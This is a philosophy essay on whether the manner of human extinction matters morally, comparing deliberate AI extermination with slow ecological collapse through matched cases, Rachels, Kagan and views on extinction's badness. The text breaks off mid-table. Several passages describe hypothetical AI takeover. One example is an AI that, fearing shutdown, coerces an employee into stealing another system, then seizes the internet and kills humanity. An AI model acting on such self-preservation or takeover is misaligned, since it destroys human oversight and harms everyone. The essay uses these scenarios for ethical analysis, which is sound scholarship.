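# Does it matter morally how humanity ends? Deliberate extermination by machines and gradual collapse compared

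## The two endings and the four questions to ask of them

The ethics of human extinction is a young branch of moral philosophy. People who work in it ask whether the end of humanity would be bad, what would make it bad, and whether causing it or letting it happen would be wrong. Part of the subject concerns how humanity ends. In one ending, machines would kill everyone on purpose. In another, people would wear down the soil, water and living things they depend on until their societies failed, without anyone intending it.

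In the extermination, AI systems that control laboratories, factories and weapons might set out to kill every human being, either as an end in itself or because living people stand in the way of another goal. They would release engineered diseases, cut off food and power, and send armed drones after the survivors, leaving nobody alive within weeks.

The collapse takes generations. The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) traces how such a decline could begin. As forests, soils and reefs degrade, crops fail, fisheries shrink and water runs short. Famine follows, then migration, political instability and war, and each kind of damage makes the others worse. Small parts of this chain have already happened. Between 2012 and 2014, a disease called coffee leaf rust left many Central American farmers with no crop, and by some estimates it displaced 373,000 people.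 Much of the damage comes from ordinary work, and the assessment names food production as the largest cause of biodiversity loss on land. It gives a "realistic possibility" (40 to just under 50 per cent on its scale) that some ecosystems start to fail from 2030, but with low confidence in the timing. The assessment describes a reasonable worst case for security planners and does not forecast extinction.

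### Extinction and collapse

Extinction means the death or disappearance of every human being, with no human descendants. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, compares it to the extinction of the dodo, a species that died out when its last member died. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived.

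The clause about descendants matters because many futurists use "humanity" to mean our species and any successors, including artificial ones. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, warns that two people who both oppose "human extinction" may want opposite things if one of them would be content to see *Homo sapiens* replaced. Under the wider usage, machines that had killed everyone might count as humanity's successors, and the extermination would then not be an extinction. The narrow definition avoids that odd result but leaves open whether anything of value would survive in the machines.

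Collapse means a large and lasting loss of population, institutions and technology, which may or may not end in extinction. (Ecologists use the word differently, for a forest or reef that passes a threshold and can no longer keep its structure or function.) For Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022), in *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, the heart of the matter is government: a civilization has collapsed when it can no longer maintain security, the rule of law and the supply of basic necessities such as food and water. They describe three grades:

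- **Local collapse.** Vulnerable places fail while the rest of the world largely adapts. A suggested example is the Syrian civil war, which followed a kind of drought that climate change had made more than twice as likely.
- **The broken world.** Cities and some whole states fail across the globe, and those that hold on go short of food and water. The name comes from the philosopher Tim Mulgan.
- **Global collapse.** People have all but abandoned the large cities, no working nation state remains, and the world's population has fallen significantly.

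A local collapse could spread into a global one over a century or more. How it would spread is partly guesswork, as Steel and colleagues admit, because historians and archaeologists have only local cases to study.

Even a global collapse would leave people alive, perhaps a great many. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) considers a catastrophe that kills 99.9 per cent of humanity and leaves 8 million survivors in 800 separate groups of 10,000. If each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all 800 die out is about 1 in 3,000 (0.99^800). With 80 groups of 100,000 the chance rises to 45 per cent, but that assumes almost any community of 100,000 people would die out, which Rodriguez does not believe. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely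 than not only when the number of survivors drops to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

As Rodriguez notes, the weak point of the estimate is its assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. The more correlated their fates are, the more the estimate understates the danger. Worldwide harvest failures would correlate them to some degree, and an enemy that hunted for survivors would do so far more. The estimate also covers only the generation after the catastrophe, so it leaves out a second disaster and centuries of stagnation, either of which could matter a good deal in a slow decline.

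Whether survivors could rebuild is a separate question from how long the collapse lasts, since a collapse might last for centuries and still be recoverable. By Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, a collapse is irreversible only if the survivors have permanently lost the conditions for restoring a viable civilization. Failing to recover by a particular date does not prove that they have.

Some cases fall between collapse and extinction. In one that Finneron-Burns calls Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive and reproduce but can never rebuild the population. Humanity is not extinct in this case, but she doubts that anyone who worries about extinction would be comforted to learn that a few happy people had survived. People's concern about extinction may therefore extend to cases that the definition excludes.

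### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. A person can fear a painful death without fearing nonexistence, or fear both.

Torres imagines asking two people whether extinction by pandemic would be bad. Both say yes, but for different reasons. One is thinking of the suffering and the roughly 8 billion lives cut short. The other counts all of that and also the people who would now never exist. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people might live if humanity lasted another 10 million years. Some philosophers think the badness lies wholly in going extinct, others think being extinct is a further loss, and a minority think being extinct would be better than carrying on.

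If both endings lead to extinction, no people remain in either case, though extermination leaves machines behind and collapse leaves a depleted biosphere. The process of going extinct differs much more, because extermination brings weeks of terror while collapse brings generations of hunger and conflict. A collapse that leaves survivors can involve much of the suffering of going extinct without humanity ever becoming extinct.

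### How extinction became a moral question

The idea of extinction is much newer than stories about the end of the world. Moynihan (2020) observes in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that in the old myths the end always has a meaning, and value survives through gods, an afterlife or a reborn world. Nobody pictured a physical universe that continued without us. Torres gives two reasons why Western thinkers took so long to do so. Most of them accepted the Great Chain of Being, the idea that creation was complete and perfect and that no species could ever disappear from it. Most were also Christians, who believed that eternal life would follow the end of this world. Fossils discredited the Great Chain, and by 1800 the naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species. Religious belief among the educated weakened later in the nineteenth century.

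Both kinds of ending appeared together as early as 1844, when the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky, reacting to Thomas Malthus's theory of overpopulation, imagined a humanity that exhausts its resources, watches its civilization collapse and then blows itself up. Moynihan counts this as the first speculation about extinction through human action. Such extinction remained mostly a subject for speculation until nuclear weapons made it a matter of policy. The systematic study of gradual decline probably began with Jay Forrester's "World Dynamics", according to *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), a paper on the mathematical modelling of societal collapse.

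Researchers now think that most of the risk of extinction comes from human activity. Asteroids and supervolcanoes remain threats, but Torres singles out nuclear war, engineered pandemics and perhaps artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) as new ones. The change matters for ethics because when people create the danger, we can ask whether they are acting wrongly. Even so, philosophers only began to explore a range of answers systematically around 2015.

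### One death, four questions

A woman touches the metal gate of a field and dies of an electric shock. In one version, her neighbour has wired the gate to the mains to kill her. In another, an electrician in a hurry has left a live cable lying against it. In a third, lightning strikes the gate as she touches it. Suppose her pain, the hour of her death and her family's grief are the same in every version.

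**How bad is her death?** This question is about an event. She loses the same years of life whether a neighbour, a careless tradesman or a storm kills her. Some philosophers hold that a murder is still a worse event than an equally deadly accident, but they need an argument based on something other than the harm to her.

**Did anyone act wrongly?** This question is about acts. The neighbour did wrong by trying to kill her, and the electrician did wrong by being careless. Lightning does not act, so it cannot do wrong.

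**Who is to blame?** Blame falls on an agent, and an agent can act wrongly without deserving all the blame. If the electrician's employer had kept him at work for twenty hours and threatened to dismiss him if he stopped, leaving the cable there would still have been wrong, but much of the blame would shift to the employer. An agent can also be to blame without intending harm. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* entry gives the example of a drunk driver who kills someone by accident.

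**What should people do?** This question is about future action, and the answer need not depend on who is to blame. A village that loses ten people a year to lightning and none to murder has good reason to buy lightning conductors before it hires a detective, even though lightning is nobody's fault.

People who talk about extinction often treat the first two questions as one. Finneron-Burns separates them in a parenthesis when she supposes that most people find extinction obviously "extremely bad (or wrong, depending on its cause)". With the questions kept separate, someone could consistently hold that the extermination and the collapse are equally bad as events, that the extermination involves the graver wrong, that blame for the collapse is spread thinly across billions of people, and that governments should nevertheless spend their next pound on preventing the collapse. Someone else could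 just as consistently accept the first three judgements but think the pound should go to preventing the extermination.

### Families of moral theory

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that leads to the best outcome, or to the best outcome one could expect. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure outcomes by the well-being of everyone affected. On this approach, we can't say much about who acts wrongly in bringing about an ending until we know how bad that ending would be.

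Duty-based ethics, or deontology, holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce a better result. The usual example is killing one innocent person to save several others. Many deontologists also think that intended harm is harder to justify than the same harm caused as a side effect.

Contractualists ask what people could justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object, and only on their own behalf, which makes it hard to account for people who will never exist.

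Virtue ethicists start from character and ask what a just, kind and sensible person would do. They can criticize an act because it expresses cruelty, greed or thoughtlessness, even when the act alone makes no noticeable difference to the outcome.

### Agents and intentions

An agent does things because of what it wants and what it believes about the world. On the most widely accepted theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an action is intentional because of its causal connection to certain mental states of the agent. A bear that raids a tent for food is an agent, but a flood that sweeps the tent away is not. Ordinary adults, unlike bears, are also moral agents, which means that they can act on moral reasons and that others can fairly blame them when they do not.

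An intention is what an agent aims at, either as an end or as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three common uses of the word. For example, a farmer intends in winter to clear a patch of forest next spring. When spring comes, he clears it with the intention of planting soy, and he clears it intentionally. If he also knows that fewer trees will mean slightly less rain for the farms downwind, he foresees that loss but does not intend it, because his plan would succeed just as well if the rain kept falling. Many such plans, each with a small foreseen or unnoticed harm, could add up to a collapse that no one intended.

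On the same definition, machines that killed everyone to secure resources or to prevent their own shutdown would intend those deaths as a means, if machines can intend anything, which philosophers dispute. Machines could also cause an extinction that neither they nor anyone else intended. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that badly specified objectives or unsafe incentives inside organizations could lead to catastrophe without any hostility from the machine. Moynihan dates an early example to 2000, from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis might unwittingly exterminate humanity by turning all available matter, including people, into computing hardware. A slow collapse could include deliberate killing, if a government starved a rival region to keep the last good harvests for itself. Someone who finds the extermination more horrifying than the collapse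 may therefore be reacting to the intention behind it, or only to the machines, the speed or the number of dead.

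## Setting up cases in which only the agency differs

As they would probably happen, the extermination and the collapse differ not only in intention but also in speed, pain, warning time, the number of survivors, the chance of rebuilding and what is left behind. Any of these other differences could make one ending seem worse, and they don't all count against the same ending.

The collapse may involve more pain, since generations of hunger might add up to more suffering than a few weeks of killing. Similarly, James Rachels (1975) noted in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* that a dying patient whose doctors merely withhold treatment may suffer for longer than one who gets a lethal injection. A collapse would also probably spare some people, so someone who thinks the extermination is worse may only be thinking that 8 billion deaths are worse than 7 billion. Warning time mostly affects blame, since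 people who ignore a danger for fifty years have less excuse than people who learn of it on the day.

### Rachels's two drownings

Rachels had a similar problem on a smaller scale when he asked whether killing someone is worse in itself than letting someone die. He couldn't settle this with typical cases, because the killings people read about in newspapers are mostly murders, while the familiar cases of letting die involve doctors who act out of kindness. He therefore made up a case of killing and a case of letting die that were alike in everything else.

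Smith will inherit a large sum if his six-year-old cousin dies. One evening he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones also stands to inherit a large sum if his own six-year-old cousin dies, and he plans to kill him the same way. But as Jones walks into the bathroom, he sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones stands there, ready to push the boy's head back under if he has to, but the boy drowns without Jones touching him.

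Rachels saw no moral difference between the two men, and thought it would be no defense for Jones to say that he had only let the child die. He concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, and that most killings look worse because of other factors, such as the killer's motive.

To use the method on extinction, we hold the deaths, the suffering and everything else fixed and change only the mode of agency, meaning how agents bring about the outcome. A gardener can test a fertilizer in the same way, by preparing two beds with the same soil, seed and water and fertilizing only one, so that any difference in the crop must come from the fertilizer.

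### Six endings with the same deaths

Suppose that 8 billion people are alive when the world's harvests begin to fail, and that the last of them dies five years later. Most die of hunger or of the diseases that follow it, and their suffering is the same in every case. They leave no descendants. Any machines stop working soon after the last death, so humanity has no artificial successors either. The land and sea also end up in the same condition in every case. Only the cause of the failed harvests varies.

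1. Machines destroy the harvests because they want humans gone.
2. Machines pursuing another goal, such as building more computers, take the farmland and water that people need to live. They foresee that everyone will die.
3. A machine-run economy starves humanity. Farmland goes to the highest bidder and the highest bidders are machines, but no person or system intends anyone's death.
4. People go on using soil and water at a rate that they know risks collapse. The harvests fail and everyone dies.
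5. People use soil and water at the same rate without knowing the risk, and everyone dies.
6. A volcanic eruption darkens the sky for years, and everyone dies.

Cases 1 and 2 differ in the machines' aim. If people had found another source of food, the machines in case 1 would have failed, while those in case 2 would have lost nothing. Cases 4 and 5 differ in what people know, and cases 5 and 6 differ in whether people cause the disaster.

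Other pairs isolate agency less well. Cases 2 and 4 differ in whether machines or people bring about the end, but they also differ in two other ways. The machines in case 2 foresee the deaths for certain, while the people in case 4 know only that they are running a risk. The people in case 4 also die of what they have done, along with children who had no part in it, whereas the machines in case 2 cause the deaths of others. Case 3 leaves open how much anyone foresees, so a comparison with case 2 should begin by settling that.

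Matching the cases makes them less realistic. Five years is far too long for the extermination and far too short for the collapse, and Rodriguez thinks a real collapse would probably leave some people alive. Rachels accepted a similar limitation in his own cases. He granted that doctors who let patients die are nothing like Jones, but thought the comparison still showed whether the bare difference between killing and letting die matters.

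### Who, if anyone, intends to kill?

Researchers have also sorted possible endings by intention without trying to match them in other respects. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) define "omnicide" as any event that kills all or almost all humans. Their decision tree classifies an omnicide as unintentional if no intent to kill lies behind it, and otherwise by who holds that intent: states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or the AI itself. A scenario that fits more than one of these five categories goes into the first that it fits. They write a story for each category.

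In the unintentional story, robots win legal rights, join the workforce and soon become the world's main producers and consumers. Farming earns less than covering the same fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines, so food runs short. People protest, but they have little money and few votes. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them "as pests". Most of the rest starve within a few years after the world gives up farming.

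In the AI-intent story, a system that produces entertainment for social media realizes that people might switch it off, so it bribes and frightens an employee of another company into stealing a more general AI for it. The two systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots. A war between people who accept their rule and people who resist it kills a large part of humanity. The survivors lead pleasant lives under the machines until the economy no longer needs them. The machines then harvest the living world, including humans, as building materials and fuel for a new generation of carbon-based AI.

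The unintentional story is close to case 3, and it resembles what other researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of the economy and politics. It isn't a pure example, because the machines deliberately kill the violent protesters, although most of the deaths come from hunger and would presumably have happened anyway. Critch and Tsimerman also describe the deaths as a side effect that many accept as inevitable, which moves the story towards case 2. Somebody would probably notice that the economy was starving people.

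The killing at the end of the AI-intent story falls between cases 1 and 2. The machines do not want humans gone for its own sake, as they do in case 1, and would presumably have left people alone if human bodies had been no use to them. In case 2, the machines take only things that people need, and their plan would work just as well if everyone survived. In the story, they take the people themselves, which nobody can survive. Whether such a death is intended or only foreseen matters to anyone who accepts the doctrine of double effect, which makes intended harm harder to justify. The story also ends with artificial successors, which the six cases rule out.

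Critch and Tsimerman use "intentional" more broadly than the six cases do. By analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, they count the whole omnicide as intentional if someone intends to kill only some people and almost everyone dies as a result. In their story about states, governments program fleets of drones to hit back whenever a rival crosses a line, each response crosses another line, and the fighting grows into a world war. No government in the story set out to end humanity, so an ending can count as intentional on their tree and still differ from case 1 in the respect that matters most here.

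### Kagan's objection

Suppose someone finds cases 1 and 2 equally wrong. Using Rachels's method, they would conclude that aiming at death is no worse than foreseeing it. Shelly Kagan argued in *The additive fallacy* (1988) that this kind of inference is a mistake.

Different pairs of cases give contradictory results, which is one sign that something is wrong. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, Fiona Woollard describes a mountain rescuer driving two injured people to hospital, both of whom will die if she is delayed. In one version, she passes a trapped man with a boulder rolling towards him and drives on without freeing him. In the other, the boulder blocks the road, and she can get through only by pushing it onto the trapped man. In both versions she saves two people and a boulder crushes one, yet driving on seems permissible and pushing the boulder does not. The two rescues suggest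 that the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters a great deal morally, while the two drownings suggest that it doesn't matter at all.

According to Kagan, arguments from matched cases assume that a factor which matters anywhere must make a difference everywhere. He thought this assumption rests on the idea that each feature of an act contributes a fixed amount of good or bad, and that the act's moral status is the total. But the features might not simply add up. Suppose we could score the wrongness of an act. If intention adds ten points, it adds them in every pair. If it doubles the score from the rest of the case, it adds a hundred points to an act that already scores a hundred and nothing to an act that scores zero. There might also be a ceiling, so that an intention to kill makes no difference to an act that is already as bad as an act can be. The gardener's trial has the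 same weakness, because fertilizer does nothing for a bed that gets no water, and it would be rash to conclude from two dry beds that fertilizer never works.

A view that comes from Kant gives a clear example of a factor whose effect depends on its surroundings. On this view, happiness makes things better when a virtuous person enjoys it and worse when a vicious person does. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, uses the example to argue that the trouble lies in a naive kind of addition, on which the value of two facts together is always the sum of their separate values:

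v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

This rule cannot be right. If we put X in place of Y, "X and X" is just X, so v(X) = 2v(X), and everything has a value of zero. The problem is that the rule counts twice whatever the two facts have in common. Brown's more careful rule counts the common part once, and it allows one person's happiness to make things better and another's to make them worse. This preserves the idea that values add up, but it doesn't save the argument based on matched cases, because we still can't assume that a factor's effect in one pair of cases will be the same in the next.

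Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, reaches a similar result about reasons. Keeling argues that simple addition cannot account for both the cases where either of two factors is enough to make an act obligatory and the cases where both factors are needed.

Roy Perrett defends the method in *Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument* (1996). He argues that if the bare difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in a well-matched pair of cases, it cannot matter in itself. But he assumes that a difference which matters in itself must make a moral difference in every pair, which Kagan denies. A defender of Rachels would do better to challenge the rescue cases, either by finding a hidden mismatch between them or by explaining why our reactions to them are unreliable.

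### Differences that a matched pair can hide

Kagan's objection matters especially for extinction because 8 billion people die in each of the six cases. Woollard quotes Richard Trammell's remark that two different wines may taste the same when both are mixed with green persimmon juice. In the drownings, the cruelty of letting a child die for money acts like the juice, and in the six cases the number of deaths could do the same. A reader who finds case 1 no worse than case 2 may have found that intention makes no difference, or may be unable to notice the difference it makes because so many people die in both.

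Asking a different question sometimes reveals a moral difference that a first comparison missed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Frances Kamm asks us to suppose that the drowned child could come back to life if one of the two men died. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose, but not Jones. If she is right, the two men differ morally, even though most people who ask which of them behaved worse see no difference.

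Warren Quinn, whom the same entry discusses, thinks that doing harm takes a stronger reason to justify than allowing it, and that people have wrongly looked for the difference elsewhere. When neither is justified, the two may be equally bad. Quinn compares this with the right to keep people out of your home. The police can override that right more easily than your neighbours can, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a neighbour.

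Nobody in the six cases has a justification, so comparing them as they stand won't show whether intention matters in a similar way. To test this, we could give the machines a very good reason, such as saving a larger population on another planet, and ask whether it would more readily justify taking the farmland than setting out to kill everyone.

The cases can also be poorly matched. Scott Hill objects that Jones could choose between killing and letting die, while Smith had no chance to let his cousin die. Hill's *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* offers a pair in which both choices are open. Jones is about to gas his cousin when he notices that an accidental gas leak will kill the child anyway. In one version he leaves the leak alone, and in the other he patches it and then releases his own gas, because he insists on killing the child himself. Hill finds the killing at least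 a bit worse. A critic could answer that the man who patches the leak is only more eager to kill the child himself. Hill replies that this eagerness would be no worse unless killing were worse than letting die.

An exact match may even be impossible, because agency brings other differences with it. People who discover that machines want them dead may feel a terror that people under a volcanic cloud do not. People in case 4 know about the danger in advance, unlike people in case 5. Hill suggests a looser standard, on which two cases match if they differ in one factor and any other differences result from it. The extra terror could then stay in case 1, but the suffering would no longer be equal. A strict match would require a further assumption, perhaps that nobody in case 1 ever learns why the harvests failed. A strict match tests whether intention matters on its own, while a loose one tests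 how much it matters together with its effects. Someone could reasonably say that intention matters little on its own but a great deal with its effects.

Comparing the six cases carefully can still teach us something. If case 1 seems worse than case 2 when everything else is equal, the reason is probably something about the machines' aim, since it can't be the extra deaths and shorter warning of a real extermination. Woollard would add that this shows only that people treat the aim as important. Showing that it is important requires connecting it with a deeper moral idea, such as a person's authority over their own body. If the two cases seem equally bad, then intention adds nothing noticeable in that setting, though it could still add something to an ending with fewer deaths or a better excuse.

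### Putting the real differences back

Before we apply a verdict from the six cases to the real endings, we need to restore the differences that the matching removed. Restoring them one at a time shows which ones change the verdict, but not how they interact. Six differences that can each be present or absent give 64 combinations, too many to judge by hand, so the following order covers each difference alone and then the combinations that seem most likely to matter.

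1. Let a few million people survive cases 4 and 5, while case 1 still kills everyone. If case 1 seems worse only now, the reason is the number of dead or extinction itself, and not the machines' aim.
2. Let those survivors rebuild after three centuries, and then suppose that they never can.
3. Shorten cases 1 and 2 to a few weeks and stretch cases 4 and 5 over two hundred years. A longer ending also includes people who are born during it, and their lives may be worth living despite the hunger.
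4. Change how much each person suffers without changing how long the ending takes.
5. Give people in case 4 fifty years' warning and people in case 1 none. This should affect blame and priorities more than it affects how bad the ending is. Critch and Tsimerman leave falling birth rates out of their taxonomy and concentrate on killings, which are more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, but urgency does not make a death worse.
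6. Let the machines in cases 1 and 2 keep running afterwards, and leave ruined soils and empty seas in cases 4 and 5.
7. Put back together any two differences that seem likely to affect each other. The chance of recovery, for example, makes no difference unless somebody survives.

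## Judging the outcome: what is lost in each case

Nearly everyone who writes about human extinction agrees that it would be bad at least because people would suffer and die early. A catastrophe gets worse as it kills more people, but writers disagree about what changes once everyone is dead. On the equivalence view, extinction adds nothing to the badness of those deaths, because nobody is left to harm. On the further-loss view, it makes the catastrophe much worse, because the future is lost too. On the pro-extinctionist view, it makes the catastrophe less bad, because human suffering is over.

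### The equivalence view

On this view, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. If everyone freely decided not to have children, and the last person died comfortably at ninety, the end of humanity would not be bad at all.

Many people resist this conclusion because they feel that the happy people who might have lived would be missing out. Narveson (1967) argued in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* that they would not. He was answering the objection that utilitarians must want as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery. Narveson imagines a country, Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness will rise because a city of very happy Martians is about to join the kingdom. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier. The birth of a happy child raises the average in the same way.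 The parents may gain from it, but the child is not made happier than before, because the child did not previously exist.

Narveson reads the duty to make people happy as conditional, meaning that if someone exists, that person should be as happy as possible. He later summed this up by saying that utilitarians are committed to making people happy, and not to making happy people. A couple who have no children do not break the duty to make people happy, just as someone who makes no promises doesn't break any. But a couple who have a child knowing that it will always be in pain do break the duty not to inflict suffering, because they have made somebody suffer. So a child's expected misery is a reason not to have it, while its expected happiness is no reason to have it.

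The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart compared a universe of one million happy beings with a universe of two million who were just as happy, and said that he could not help preferring the second. Narveson called this a matter of taste, like any other preference about population size. A reader who shares Smart's preference and thinks it is more than taste has a reason to reject the equivalence view.

Someone who holds the equivalence view can still think extinction would be the worst possible disaster. Torres, who leans towards the view, argues that a catastrophe that causes extinction differs in kind from one that does not. People facing extinction could not truthfully comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world, as people do in ordinary disasters, and their despair would add to the suffering.

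Anyone who judges how bad extinction is by the deaths it involves also needs to explain why death is bad for the person who dies. Epicurus thought it was not, since we aren't around to experience it. If he was right, machines that killed everyone instantly and painlessly would harm nobody. In *A good exit*, Handfield gives the usual answer that death deprives people of the good years they would otherwise have had, whether or not they are there to notice.

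### The further-loss view

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that leaves survivors, but he considered the difference between the two wars "very much greater". The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If civilization's whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.

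Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the happiness that future people would have had. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that even a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime, although an equivalence theorist sees nothing wrong with it. The other group cares little about total happiness and mainly about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. The highest achievements in these areas would probably come in future centuries. The two groups could disagree about a collapse. If the survivors lived contentedly as farmers for a million years but never built another university, they would preserve much of what utilitarians value but far less of what the second group values.

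Sagan (1983) reached his figure of 500 trillion future people by assuming a static population, lives of about 100 years, and a future of ten million years, roughly how long a successful species lasts. That makes 100,000 successive lifetimes, with about 5 billion people alive at any time. (With today's 8 billion, the total would be 800 trillion.) By this measure, Sagan wrote, extinction is a million times worse than a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions. He also listed losses that are harder to count, such as culture, science and the significance of our ancestors' lives, which contributed to a future that would no longer exist.

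The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that human beings are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility for what they do, so if they disappeared, morality would disappear from the world with them. He concluded that we must never act in a way that destroys the possibility of morally responsible life in the future. The number of people was irrelevant to his argument, and a few thousand survivors would be enough to keep that possibility open.

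Samuel Scheffler argues that part of valuing a friendship or a song is wanting such things to last, and extinction would end all of them at once. He also argues that many ordinary activities would lose their point for us if we learned that nobody would come after us. Handfield compares this second argument with James Lenman's suggestion that a last generation would feel much as people do on finding that they can't have the children they had planned. On either account, the people who lose something are those alive at the end, so an equivalence theorist can count the loss as part of going extinct.

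Handfield also points out that the stars will eventually burn out, so humanity can only postpone its extinction. Some generation has to be the last, and from an impersonal standpoint it isn't obvious why it should matter which. But whichever generation faces the end has a reason to postpone it, and nobody has a matching reason against doing so, because the people who would then become the last generation would otherwise not have existed.

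Counting future lives also raises a well-known problem. If more happy lives always make the world better, then for any population with excellent lives, there is a much larger population that is better even though everyone's life is barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion and looked for ways around it. One is to limit the total value that additional lives can add. If the first life adds 1 unit of value, the next ½, the next ¼ and so on, the total never reaches 2, however many people there are. Parfit discussed such limits for a given period. If the limit applies to each century separately, more centuries can still add value. He did not think the theory he built on this idea was defensible as it stood.

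### The pro-extinctionist view

Benatar (2006), in *Better Never to Have Been*, argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, and that it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out. His argument rests on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. If a person never exists, the absence of the pain they would have felt is good, even though nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of the pleasure they would have felt isn't bad, because nobody is deprived of it. Benatar says that anyone who thinks the missing pleasure is bad would have to regret that the rest of the universe is uninhabited, for the sake of the happy people who could have lived there. He infers that existing has disadvantages compared with never existing, and no real advantages.

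According to Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, if we ought to choose the better outcome, it would be wrong to choose humanity's survival, even if all the extra people were happy and made nobody else worse off.

Benatar distinguishes killing-extinction, in which something kills the members of a species until none are left, from dying-extinction, in which they live out their lives and nobody replaces them. He thinks killing-extinction is usually bad for the people who die because it cuts their lives short, and that it is also wrong when people do the killing without a proper justification. He therefore favours only dying-extinction, and most other pro-extinctionists also reject killing.

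Benatar's distinction between killing-extinction and dying-extinction doesn't depend on whether the ending is deliberate. He says that the killing may be done by people, by nature, or by people "forcing the hand of nature", which fairly describes cases 4 and 5. All six cases, including the volcano, are killing-extinctions. The ending he recommends is deliberate too, but it is a dying-extinction.

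He considers three reasons for thinking extinction bad: it might cut lives short, it might be bad for the people who come before it, and a world without people might be bad in itself. He accepts the first two and rejects the third. He asks whether six-legged animals also make the world better, and whether seven-legged ones would improve it further. He says people value a world that contains moral agents because they are moral agents themselves.

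Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, finds a gap in Benatar's main argument. Benatar assumes that a bad feature and a neutral feature must add up to something bad. Suppose we score a person's well-being in two periods of life. A life of mild pleasure and no suffering scores 1 and then 1, and Benatar grants that such a life is no worse than never existing. A life of great happiness followed by mild suffering scores 5 and then −1, and seems better than the first life. If it is better, then it is also no worse than never existing, even though it contains suffering. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, also accepts the asymmetry and denies that Benatar's conclusion follows from it.

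The same gap matters for Narveson. If a miserable life makes things worse and a happy life makes no difference, then a future with billions of happy people and a few miserable ones might seem worse than an empty one, and the equivalence view would become pro-extinctionism. Mogensen replies that happy lives can be neutral in a way that cancels out bad things. Suppose one person has a well-being of 5 and a second person could join them.

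- Adding the second person at a level of 1 is neutral, so the pair (5, 1) is not worse than the first person alone.
- The pair (4, 4) is better than (5, 1), because it has a higher total and is perfectly equal.
- So (4, 4) is not worse than the first person alone either, even though the first person has lost a unit and the new life was supposed to be neutral.

New lives could also cancel out the good things that humanity's survival would bring, which makes it hard for someone with Narveson's view of new lives to show that survival is better than extinction.

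Some pro-extinctionists are more concerned with other species. Mogensen cites Todd May's argument that we should take seriously the idea that our extinction would be desirable, because humans torment so many animals and are unlikely to stop. Anyone persuaded by this would care about the state of the land and sea afterwards. A long collapse in which humans emptied the oceans of fish before dying out could then be worse than a quick extermination that left the fish alive.

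### The six cases

The six cases are equal on all three views. An equivalence theorist counts 8 billion early deaths and the same hunger, whether machines, farmers or a volcano ruined the harvests. A further-loss theorist adds the same lost future in each case, and a pro-extinctionist weighs the same relief against the same deaths. Someone who still thinks case 1 is a worse event than case 6 must be counting something else, such as the badness of murder itself.

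The tie also requires that the same future would have followed if the disaster had not happened. Mogensen borrows an example from Jeff McMahan, in which a bus kills a young woman as she steps off the kerb. If we keep the crash and imagine only that she survived it, badly injured, for a few more weeks, she seems to have lost very little by dying. To see what she lost, we have to imagine that there was no crash. Mogensen suggests treating extinction the same way, by removing its cause as completely as possible while leaving the rest of history unchanged.

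We can easily imagine history without the volcano, and fairly easily without machines that turn on their makers. Cases 4 and 5 are harder because they are more like a death after a long illness. People have been wearing out the soil for decades, and removing that would mean rewriting much of their history. If we remove only the final failure of the harvests, they still have poor soil and a poor future, so they seem to lose less by going extinct. For a fair comparison, we have to suppose that every case cuts off the same future.

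### Putting numbers on finality

Suppose that the extermination kills all 8 billion people, while the collapse kills 7.2 billion and leaves 800 million, with a 90 per cent chance that humanity recovers. Suppose also that Sagan's 500 trillion future people would otherwise have lived. If we count only deaths, the extermination is about 1.1 times as bad as the collapse (8 ÷ 7.2). If we count expected future lives, it is 10 times as bad, because it prevents all 500 trillion, while the collapse prevents an expected 50 trillion.

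To test whether the machines' hostility explains this gap, we can swap the endings, so that the machines kill 7.2 billion people and then stop, while the collapse kills everyone.

| Ending | Deaths | Chance of recovery | Expected future lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines kill everyone | 8 billion | 0% | 500 trillion |
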